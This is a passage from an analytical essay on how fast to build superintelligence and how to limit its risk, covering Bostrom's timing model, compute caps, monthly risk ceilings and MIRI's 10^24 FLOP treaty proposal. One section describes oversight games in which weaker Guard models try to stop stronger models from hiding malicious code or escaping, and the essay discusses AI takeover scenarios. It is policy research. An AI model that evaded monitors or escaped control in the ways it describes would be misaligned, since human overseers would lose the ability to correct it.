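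Bostrom's figures also imply a loose compute cap. Compared with a successful launch, extinction loses 1,400 years per person and a permanent ban loses 1,360. If the loss from a ban is spread evenly over the 26 steps in the example model, each step loses about 52 years and D is only about 27. The best cap is then about 0.8 steps down with either tail, at a little under 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How long to wait

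The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Let p be the current probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a rate r per year. Another year's wait lowers the risk by r × p. But a share m₀ of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The year itself, lived under present conditions, is worth only m₁ of such a life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

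r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With no safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again. The faster research goes, the safer AI must become before launch. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the risk at which launching is best under its formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at most | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
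|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but the paper's own formula gives 31.)

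Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. About 21% of the people now alive would die during that time, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing the rest.

Discounting can greatly lengthen these waits. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the model is zero without discounting and 29 years at a discount rate of 3%.

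People would also disagree about the date. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait. In the case with the 9.4-year delay, his formula gives a wait of about four months for a person with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for a person with 60. A compute cap that suits a young population could deprive an old one of most of what it hoped to gain from AI.

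### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then assumes that the pace of safety research changes over time. Until someone can build a superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems, and he assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once a superintelligence exists but is not yet widely deployed, researchers can study it directly and use it in their research. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again.

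Those first 16 months roughly halve the risk, while five years of earlier work, which cuts the risk by 5% a year, lowers it by less than a quarter. If the technology is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to develop the technology, they should follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" by skipping the five years and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

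A low compute cap does the opposite, because it stops developers long before anyone has the system Bostrom wants to study. But no measurements support the schedule he assumes. A late pause also requires developers to stop just when being ahead is worth the most. Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead, so a developer acting alone could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

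Bostrom also says little about other ways to live longer. If medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, people could wait longer to build it. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the lower death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. He runs this case as a check on his results but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Existing people and future generations

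In the 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He therefore measures the loss from extinction as the years those people would have had, and adds nothing for the absence of later generations. He states this restriction and leaves the view that counts future generations for later work.

He had already set out that other view two decades earlier. Bostrom (2003) estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

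The two papers are consistent, since the earlier one already says that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. But they lead to very different advice about the same facts. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that a good future lasts a billion years. Each year of delay then loses a billionth of the future's value, and waiting is worthwhile for about 170 years instead of 9.4.

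Delay is risky even if we give full weight to future generations, because something else could cause extinction before superintelligence arrives. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each year, the best delay drops from 170 years to about 60.

Most people care about later generations to some extent, and in Bostrom's model even a little concern for them justifies a much longer wait. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people who care only about themselves should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

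### Objections to counting only life-years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects readers to take Bostrom's paper as a case for speed, and he expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also thinks the model ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

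In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he does not endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that analysing the parts separately is useful. He answers a complaint much like Haggstrom's about ignoring preferences by saying that someone can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is fair, but he thereby concedes that the cutoffs are not a guide to policy. The demand for consent also applies to a permanent ban, which would decide the matter for old and sick people who might prefer the gamble.

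Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the arithmetic would favor killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the killing would leave survivors who could have descendants.

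Bostrom replied that the simple rule only tests whether life expectancy rises, so passing it does not make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal lives. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is weaker than it may seem, because somebody would have to launch the superintelligence knowing the risk. Under his more detailed models, risks of 20% or more are also still acceptable in many cases. Delay may still be harmful, but the objection shows that adding up years of life cannot settle how much risk to impose on everyone.

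### Disasters caused by precautions

Bostrom's argument has a more general form that doesn't depend on 1,400-year lives. An argument from catastrophe usually weighs an enormous loss against a precaution that it assumes can do only ordinary harm. The conclusion can change completely if the precaution might also cause a catastrophe.

The science writer Ron Bailey made this point about climate policy when he asked why nobody had applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilisation. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes him in *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, published on Bet On It. Caplan expects climate activists to dismiss the question as a debating trick, but he sees no way to avoid answering it.

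Weitzman had raised a narrower version himself when he asked how the fat tail of climate damage compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor. He admitted that he did not know. He wrote that greenhouse gases could turn out to be a hugely expensive, irreversible mistake, but so could massive investment in replacing fossil fuels.

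Bailey's challenge is a good reply to anyone who argues for unlimited precaution just because unlimited loss is possible, since the same reasoning supports unlimited caution about the precaution. It is a weaker reply to someone who has evidence that one danger is much more likely than the other. Weitzman thought he had such evidence about climate change and asteroids. He estimated that a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact.

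For a compute cap, Bostrom lists several ways in which a pause could backfire:

- States might accuse each other of cheating and go to war, or move their AI work into secret programmes.
- The apparatus needed to enforce a worldwide prohibition could grow into a global totalitarian system.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended.
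- The world would stay exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI could reduce.

He gives no probability for any of these. He looks more favorably on a limited agreement in which, for example, the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### Astronomical values in a case for pausing

Arguments for a pause can also get their result from the size of the stakes. One published calculation compares building superintelligence by 2034, with a 50% chance that it goes well, with waiting until 2100, when the chance is 70%. It values a good outcome at $10^26, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and a bad one at −$10^18. A future without superintelligence counts as zero. Waiting until 2100 costs $10^24 if all goes well. The expected values are then

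2034: 0.5 × 10^26 − 0.5 × 10^18 ≈ 5 × 10^25

2100: 0.7 × (10^26 − 10^24) − 0.3 × 10^18 ≈ 7 × 10^25.

The calculation's author believes no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the result, but waiting is better only if a good outcome is worth more than about $3.5 × 10^24. Below that, the harm from 66 more years of ordinary death and suffering outweighs the benefit of 20 extra percentage points of safety. The assumed value is about 30 times this threshold, so the harm from delay looks trivial.

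Bostrom's life-year model reverses the ranking with the same two probabilities. A launch in 2034 gives the people alive then an average of 700 years of life. If the launch comes 66 years later, about 19% of them survive to see it, and the average is about 220 years.

The dollar figures are also a poor argument for a permanent ban. They make the gain from success 100 million times the loss from failure, so building a superintelligence would be better than never building one even if it had only a one-in-10-million chance of going well. A pause that never ends would lose the same enormous future that is used to justify pausing.

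### The example model with danger on both sides

Suppose that each tenfold tightening of the cap adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe as bad as the one the cap is meant to prevent, through war over enforcement, for instance. With no other change, the total to minimise becomes

L(d) = d + D × (p(d) + d/10,000).

Another step is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes exceeds 1/10,000 + 1/D. The 1/D term comes from the step's ordinary cost and approaches zero as D grows.

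| Cost of either catastrophe (D) | Thin tail, original | Thin tail, risk on both sides | Fat tail, original | Fat tail, risk on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.4 steps down | 2.3 steps down | 4.8 steps down | 4.7 steps down |
| 10^6 | 5.4 | 3.4 | Total ban | 11.6 |
| 10^9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | Total ban | 11.6 |

However large D becomes, the best cap is never more than 3.4 steps below 10^26 FLOP with the thin tail (about 4 × 10^22 FLOP), or 11.6 steps below it with the fat tail. Once D is large, it multiplies every term that matters on both sides, so it cancels out. Counting more future generations then makes no difference, and the best cap is the one with the lowest total probability of catastrophe. In the fat-tailed version, that probability is about 0.18% at the best cap, compared with 0.27% under a total ban and 10% with the cap at 10^26 FLOP.

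This removes the total ban, but the resulting cap is still far from moderate. At 11.6 steps down, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP, which a single H100 chip performs in roughly a quarter of a second. The result also depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is invented, like the rest of the model.

| Risk added by each step | Best cap for very large D, thin tail | Best cap for very large D, fat tail |
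|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 steps down | 1.7 steps down |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.4 | Total ban |

An added risk of 1 in 1,000 gives the same cap as a D of 1,000 did in the original model, and the other rows of the table correspond in the same way. The uncertainty about D is now uncertainty about how dangerous the treaty is. To choose a cap, planners would have to know whether lowering it further removes more risk than it adds. Nobody knows how quickly AI risk falls at levels of compute far below today's, and there is no record of AI treaties from which to estimate how often they lead to disaster.

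The added risk probably rises at low caps, because inspectors would have to police ordinary computers, and this would make the best cap higher in the fat-tailed version. Some of the risk may come from having a treaty at all, whatever the limit. This fixed risk would not change the best level for a cap, but it could be a reason to have no cap. With a very large D, a treaty would still be better in either version of the model unless the fixed risk was close to 10 percentage points. If the treaty's possible catastrophe is only half as bad as extinction, each step's added risk counts for half as much.

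None of this works if both losses are infinite, because an infinite D does not cancel and every cap again has the same expected loss. Bostrom notes that with more exotic possibilities, life expectancy might be infinite both with and without superintelligence, and he avoids the same problem by leaving them out. Planners could still choose the cap with the lowest total probability of an infinite loss, which would again be 3.4 or 11.6 steps down. But they would first have to assume that the two infinite losses were equally bad, which they could not check using expected values.

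## The AI Futures Project's monthly limit on catastrophe risk

Governments that cannot agree on how bad extinction would be could limit only its probability. A risk ceiling is the highest probability of catastrophe that a rule permits, whatever the benefits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a risk ceiling for each leading AI company in the United States.

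The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wrote its proposals in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on slowing AI development. It lists four options for the government. The first three are to pause improvements to the most capable models, to make companies spend minimum shares of their compute on customers and on published safety research, or to ban companies from using their newest models for AI research. The fourth is the risk ceiling, which the group thinks would be best if done well but is the hardest to prepare.

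### How the limit would work

Several outside organisations would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate the probability that the company's work in a coming period causes an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require it to stay below a limit, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month".

A company could meet the limit in any way that convinced the assessors. It could train more slowly, choose a less efficient but safer design, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. A compute cap, by contrast, forbids a large training run even if the developer can show that the run is safe.

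AI Futures Project bases the 1% limit on what it thinks the United States could achieve without falling behind China, not on how much danger people should tolerate. In an example it gives "for the sake of example", AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work. In that example, the period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the limit could reduce to about 40%.

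Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to about 0.95% per company per month. If slowing down lengthened that period by the year that the group thinks China would need to catch up, the same 40% would come to only 0.57% per company per month. The monthly figure is an average, and the group would set a higher maximum for any one month because the early months are probably safer than the late ones.

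### A rule without the size of the loss

In the example model, planners who minimise expected loss look for the d that makes d + D × p(d) smallest. Planners with a ceiling c look for the smallest d at which

p(d) ≤ c.

This condition does not include D, so raising D from a thousand to a billion, or to infinity, does not change the cap. Counting more future generations therefore cannot push the cap towards zero.

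The ceiling also has the drawback of leaving out the cost of tightening the cap. With the thin tail, a cap at 10^25 FLOP meets a 1% ceiling. Tightening it one more step would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% at a cost of 1 unit, which is worthwhile if D is above about 110, but the ceiling doesn't require it. Unlike a probability floor, a ceiling doesn't imply that the remaining risk is unimportant, so planners could use one as a minimum standard and still take inexpensive precautions beyond it.

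Background risk also matters more under a ceiling than when minimizing expected loss. A constant 5% background risk barely changes the cap that minimizes expected loss, but no cap could meet a 1% ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assessing only the risk that each company's own work creates.

The size of the loss can still influence people's choice of c. Under Kent's standard for particle colliders, for example, the acceptable probability falls as the number of lives at stake rises, and anyone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad will want c to be zero. A ceiling keeps the size of the loss from determining the cap only if people agree on c and then stick to it.

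### What 1% a month adds up to

If one company stays exactly at the limit for a year, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4%.

The table extends this to more companies and longer periods, assuming that all the companies operate at the limit and that their risks are independent.

| Companies at the limit | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
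| 3 | 30.4% | 41.9% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 83.6% | 95.1% |

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring repeated risks by the "control half life", the time until the chance that humans have kept control of AI falls to half. If each company has a 1% risk of losing control each month, the half life is 69 months with one company and 23 months with three.

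A limit for each company therefore permits more danger whenever a new company enters the market. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, similarly points out that discussions of risk management often look at one company at a time, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. A single limit shared by all companies would fix this, but the government would have to divide it among competitors.

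### One in 100 million a year

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a far lower number in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk humanity would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". One company running a 1% risk each month would have an annual risk about 11 million times higher.

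Russell's standard is that AI should pose no more risk than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. Kent objected to the same comparison for colliders on the grounds that one danger does not excuse another, and his objection applies here too. Russell's figure is also a judgement about what people would accept, and he cites no evidence for it in the quoted exchange.

People refuse much smaller gambles than the AI Futures Project's. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would decline. The example shows that a 1% risk is too high for a trivial benefit. It is less relevant to a patient who would otherwise die soon, which is how Bostrom sees the choice. A single number for everyone has to cover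 both kinds of case.

Russell has also urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV reported from the 2026 AI summit in India. The AI Futures Project likewise wants several limits, for outcomes ranging from lesser catastrophes to extinction. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a 2025 survey of 166 experts, found that participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

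### Tegmark's Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability before anyone argues about the limit. In 2025 he said the builders of superintelligence must calculate the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control over it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed risk limit for the first atomic test, which Tegmark's paper with Engels and colleagues gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure usually given.

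That paper tries out a way to calculate such a number. Language models play games in which a weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini" from doing things such as hiding malicious code or escaping from a fictional company. The results give each model a rating like a chess player's. Engels and colleagues consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the success rates. When the strongest model is rated 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% of the time in the escape game. A judge who guessed in the debate game would be right half the time.

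PC Gamer also reports that Tegmark's calculation put the probability of a threat to humanity at 90%. The paper's conclusion gives no such value for the constant, and describes expert opinion as ranging from negligible to more likely than not. The closest results in the paper are failure rates of about 90% in the escape and malicious-code games. Researchers had told the models in those games to misbehave, and nobody knows how the rates relate to the chance that a real system escapes. The method is still useful, because others can repeat the tests and find out whether the rates improve.

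### Gan's ceiling with a deadline

A ceiling on risk may conflict with a limit on delay. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when governments can promise both. In the model, an AI developer divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already, is

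[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and h(F) is the danger of using it. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it disappears during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The final model, without any safety knowledge, has a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach ln(57), or about 4.05. If all compute went into safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so compliance takes at least

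4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline is 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus a 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both commitments.

One policy that can keep them starts with a year in which all compute goes into safety research. Compute quadruples in that year, so the developer can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69 times, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

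Under the ceiling alone, the hazard could stay at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, which would give a 77.2% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated policy has a much lower risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Gan notes that a budget for the total hazard would limit the probability directly.

Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements: the 18 months, the 75%, the fall to 40%, the three companies and the year of delay. Gan chose others for illustration, such as how fast compute grows and how much of the danger comes late. Gan set the productivity of safety research at the level needed for a one-year pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. That value therefore reflects the group's optimism about safety research rather than a measurement.

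The same formula gives a rough idea of how long compliance would take under other ceilings. Under the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% for each company, it takes at least 19.3 months. Under Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year, it takes 93 months, and the developer breaks the limit on the first day because its starting model is already about three million times too dangerous.

If safety research turns out to be weak, a ceiling delays development. Under Gan's version of the rule, development slows just enough to stay at the ceiling. It finishes 25 months late if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research produced nothing, the final model would never be allowed. A ceiling can therefore still lead to a permanent halt, but this would happen because nobody had learned to make AI safer rather than because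 someone had assumed a larger loss.

### Ceilings in the example model

Turning a ceiling into a compute cap means solving p(d) = c. With the thin tail this gives

d = log10(0.1/c),

and with the fat tail

1 + d = √(0.1/c).

The table also gives the D at which planners who minimised expected loss would choose the same cap.

| Ceiling | Cap, thin tail (FLOP) | Equivalent D, thin tail | Cap, fat tail (FLOP) | Equivalent D, fat tail |
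|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^25 | 43 | 10^23.8 | 158 |
| 0.1% | 10^24 | 430 | 10^17 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^23 | 4,300 | None | None |
| 1 in 100 million | 10^19 | 43 million | None | None |

A 1% ceiling gives a moderate cap with either tail, but it implies a low value for human survival. If each step costs 1% of a year's consumption, a D of 158 makes extinction as bad as losing about 1.6 years of consumption. Even if each step costs that much every year for 40 years, extinction is only as bad as losing 63 years of consumption, about a third of the 180 years that Jones derived from what US agencies pay to save lives.

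With the fat tail, no cap meets Russell's limit, because even a total ban leaves a risk of about 1 in 7,300. The fat-tailed cap is more sensitive to the risk limit than to the loss D. Making D ten times larger multiplies 1 + d by about 2.2, while making the limit ten times stricter multiplies it by about 3.2. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% moves the cap by almost seven steps.

The calculation treats each ceiling as a limit on the total probability over the life of the treaty. If the model's probabilities covered one year, a limit of 1% a month would permit a risk of 11.4% over that year. The risk with the cap at 10^26 FLOP is 10%, so the cap could stay there.

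### Whether anyone can measure the probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government should rely on such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with a record of thousands of small impacts. But no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to estimate its risk, and there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

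We can't tell from track records who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never reports less than 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second, and under another, about a trillion. This is a problem for any ceiling at or below 1%. An assessor who never reported less than 1% would never certify that a company met Russell's limit, and nobody could show that the assessor was biased.

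Averaging the assessors' estimates does not remove the difficulty. Suppose four of five equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 10%. The average is 2.1%, so the company breaks a 1% limit that four of the five think it meets easily. The median is 0.1%, so using it would let the company pass, but would give no weight to the one assessor who might have noticed a risk the others missed.

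The AI Futures Project concedes that companies will probably press assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that a risk report by METR, a group that tests AI models, contains no numerical estimate of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

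One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that every rule implies some probability, even if nobody states it, so people who oppose all limits because the probabilities are unreliable are relying on one too. If D is 18,000, as Jones's figures imply, refusing to lower the cap by even one step makes sense only if that step would remove a risk of less than 1 in 18,000.

AI as Normal Technology offers a partial answer. It holds that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government must justify limiting developers but not leaving them alone. This presumption against limits is weaker when the developers may kill people who never agreed to the risk.

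The reply is also not enough to justify a monthly ceiling, because assessors enforcing one must tell a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk for a particular company in a particular month. Planners need only believe that a first step down in the compute cap removes a risk above 1 in 18,000 to support it, and many of the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust would put the risk above that level. Wide disagreement about the probability is therefore a stronger objection to a risk ceiling than to a compute cap, which inspectors can check by counting FLOP.

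If the assessors cannot tell whether a system meets the limit, the result depends on who has to prove the case. Russell, in a statement on the US Senate's website, says developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Under that rule, a limit of one in 100 million would stop development until someone found a way to show that a system met it. If regulators instead had to prove that a company was over the limit, it would stop almost no development.

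## MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP

Inspectors can enforce a compute cap by counting FLOP, but someone must first choose the limit. The strictest detailed proposal comes from MIRI, whose researchers believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Despite their view of the danger, they stop well short of banning all training, for reasons that have little to do with expected loss.

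### What the agreement would ban

| Activity | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban it |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approve each run in advance and monitor it |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Move the chips into a monitored facility |
| Using models that already exist | Allow it, whatever their size |

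Post-training is further training of a finished model, for example to improve its reasoning. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. Two well-known open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each used four or five times that much compute, so the agreement would have banned both.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and could change the thresholds. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also lets the treaty's council, by a two-thirds vote, permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

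MIRI kept the same thresholds through 2026. They appear in MIRI's *Summary* from May and in the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* from July.

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, already had two levels, a ban above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulation above a "Danger Threshold". Its ban covered possessing and using the most powerful systems as well as building them, whereas MIRI would let people keep the models they have. Koopmanschap and Barten list a Miotti proposal that bans training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and regulates it above 10^25.

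The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, used 500 times the compute MIRI would allow. Many leading models are closer to the limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a December 2026 statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less.

### Driving through fog

MIRI explains the limit in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers can predict how a model's error in predicting text, known as its loss, will fall as they add compute. But these predictions assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which are improving quickly, and nobody can reliably infer a model's real-world abilities from its loss.

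MIRI also thought that the frontier models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing to do is brake hard. The argument only requires the driver to believe that going over the cliff is much worse than stopping. It doesn't involve multiplying anything by the value of the future.

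Taken literally, though, the comparison to a car supports stopping at the 2025 frontier, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's limit is 500 times lower, and algorithmic progress may explain much of the gap. MIRI expected a treaty to take effect one or two years later, when the same compute would train a better model. Holding AI at the 2025 frontier after two years would require a limit of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or about 10^24 if it falls twentyfold. On the slower estimate, MIRI's limit would push AI well below the 2025 frontier. MIRI defends this as a precaution because it doesn't know how far beyond the frontier the danger begins.

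### What keeps the limit above zero

MIRI says its aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and that too low a limit would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". People would keep today's models and lose only future improvements. MIRI also doesn't want to interfere with ordinary computing or catch people who break the rules by mistake.

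Difficulty of enforcement is another reason not to set the limit much lower, although MIRI gives it little weight. One H100 performs 10^20 FLOP in a little over a day, so a limit at that level would mean policing single chips. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find even clusters of 16 chips.

These considerations wouldn't stop someone from lowering the limit further if they thought that small runs carried an appreciable risk of an unbounded loss. MIRI keeps its limit where it is because it judges small runs safe enough, which it openly calls a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts, and that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. Monitoring hedges the first bet, since inspectors could pause a run between the two thresholds if the model showed worrying abilities.

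MIRI's main argument for having a treaty at all also does not depend on unbounded losses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, because other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This argument is close to a risk ceiling. It gives a strong reason to act on a 10% risk, but it cannot justify 10^24 FLOP over other limits without an estimate of the risk that remains at that limit. In the example model, the remaining risk is 0.1% with the thin tail and 1.1% with the fat tail.

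### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

MIRI based its threefold figure on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers models up to 2023. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP does the work of today's 10^26 after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, and an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are combined. The post forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from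 2 to 200.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of today's 10^26 | Years until 10^22 FLOP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 1.1 | 2.2 |

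The last column matters because nobody would have to report a run below 10^22 FLOP.

These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and can tune models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them. The table may also overstate how quickly a cap would erode. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If runs could no longer grow, this kind of progress would mostly stop. However, the evidence comes from experiments below 10^18 FLOP, so applying it at 10^24 is a long extrapolation.

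Better training data would still make the cap less effective. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a small model trained on a large model's outputs had 97% of the large model's capabilities but used only 3% as much training compute. MIRI's agreement leaves today's largest models in use, so developers could train smaller models on their outputs.

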